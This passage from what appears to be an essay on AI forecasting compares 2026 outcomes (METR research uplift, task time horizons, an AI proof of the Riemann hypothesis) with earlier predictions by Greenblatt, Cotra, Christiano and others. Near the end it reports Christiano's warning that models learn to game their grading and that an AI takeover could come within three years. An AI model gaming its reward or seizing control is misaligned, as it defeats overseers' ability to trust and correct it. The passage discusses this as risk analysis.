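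METR's figures imply that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, a gain of 70%, while Greenblatt had expected 15% to 30%. Greenblatt's forecast may not have been too low, though, because METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. With AI responsible for 80% of that smaller increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.06. AI would then have multiplied it by 1.3/1.06, or about 1.23, which is in the middle of Greenblatt's range.

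Much of the error was in estimates of what AI was already doing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI was making research labour 1.7 times as productive, and uses Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times for coding. Less than three months later, Cotra put Anthropic's labour uplift at about 10 times. For both Greenblatt's and Cotra's estimates to be right, the extra labour from AI would have had to grow from 0.7 to 9 times the human contribution, doubling about every three weeks. Nobody has proposed that it grew that fast, so at least one of the estimates was probably badly wrong when it was made.

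Forecasters may have underestimated how much AI was speeding up work because they relied on the most careful measurements. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimates of uplift in response. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI very useful were less willing to take part. Forecasters also had good reasons to discount the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, since people had overestimated AI's help before, but they discounted it too much if METR's November assessment is right.

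Some people expected the speed-up. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many others hadn't, because people inside the companies had been warning loudly that progress was faster than outsiders thought. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave that about a 6% chance under his own definition of the term. OpenAI, by its own assessment, met its September 2026 deadline for an automated research intern.

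These forecasts deserve more weight than they got, but they are hard to score. Greenblatt wished that Anthropic had defined its prediction more precisely and added intermediate ones. The prediction is also still unresolved, and a doubled pace of research is much less than Anthropic predicted. Company insiders had private data and commercial incentives to sound optimistic, and an outsider could not tell beforehand whether the data or the incentives explained their confidence.

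### Trend lines against judgement

Simple extrapolation and expert judgement can be compared directly on the time horizon. The first three rows below start from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, from November 2025, when the model was released, and project it forward one year along each of METR's trends. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the time horizon for the end of that year.

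| Forecast | Longest 50% time horizon, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 37 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 91 hours |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile | 15 to 40 hours |
| Outcome in November 2026 | About a working week (40 hours) |

Cotra started from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her forecast to 24 because recent growth might be faster. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The outcome was at the top of her range. The trend since 2023 came closest, but nobody could have known in January that it would be more accurate than the other two. METR also changed its tasks during the year, so a difference of a few hours is not meaningful.

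Elaborate forecasting models did no better on this measure. A trajectory from the AI Futures Project's older model, set to match the speed of *AI 2027*, had the time horizon at 80% reliability reaching three working weeks by the end of 2026. A similar trajectory from its newer model had it reaching about a year. In November, AI models had a horizon of about one week at 50% reliability, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter. Naam found a still larger gap on real work, where the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's.

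As of November 2026, *AI 2027* had greatly overestimated the length of task that AI could complete and slightly underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Forecasters who extended METR's trends came within about a factor of two on task length. Hardly anyone, Davidson included, forecast the research speedup well, because it also depends on how much a given level of AI ability helps researchers, and there was no reliable trend for that.

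Greenblatt attributed part of his error to differences between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's test set. The factor seemed to be about 20, and possibly well over 100. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's set. A company that can turn much of its research into easily checked tasks would therefore get far more help from AI than one would expect from the average horizon. Greenblatt concluded that AI was useful at a lower level of ability than he had thought, and he raised his forecast of progress for the year.

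### The mathematics of 2026

AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 16 months after the first gold medals. The forecasts described here include no dated forecast of that proof. The Olympiad bet covered contest problems that people had already solved, and ended in 2025. The measures reported in the AI Futures Project's grading covered coding, business and computing power.

Christiano's comments are indirect evidence of how surprising the result was. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any contest up to 2025. He did not publish a probability for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, but given that earlier forecast, it would presumably have been much lower.

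The time between the two results would have been hard to forecast from contest scores in any case. An AI that scores 35 of 42 can gain at most seven more points, and those points do not measure how close it is to solving a research problem that has been unsolved since 1859. A trend in Olympiad scores would have stopped being useful in 2025, just before the results that mattered most.

### How the debaters read events now

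Cotra, who took part in the 2021 discussions, has publicly changed her views the most. She called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that, taken naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the team behind *AI 2027*, had projected.

Yudkowsky's objection to OpenAI's loss chart is a criticism of forecasting that applies whether or not progress was smooth. His main prediction from 2021, that economic growth would stay ordinary until AI suddenly killed everyone, is still untested.

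In 2022 Christiano gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worried that models are rewarded in training for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

This warning is about risk, and Christiano could give it while still thinking that AI improves in small steps. But it is hard to reconcile with his old economic test. For world output to double over four complete years by November 2029, those years must have begun in November 2025. If the economy grew 3% in the first year, it would have to grow about 25% in each of the other three. A takeover within his three years would therefore probably come before the slow takeoff he predicted in 2018, even if every model until then were only slightly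 better than the last.
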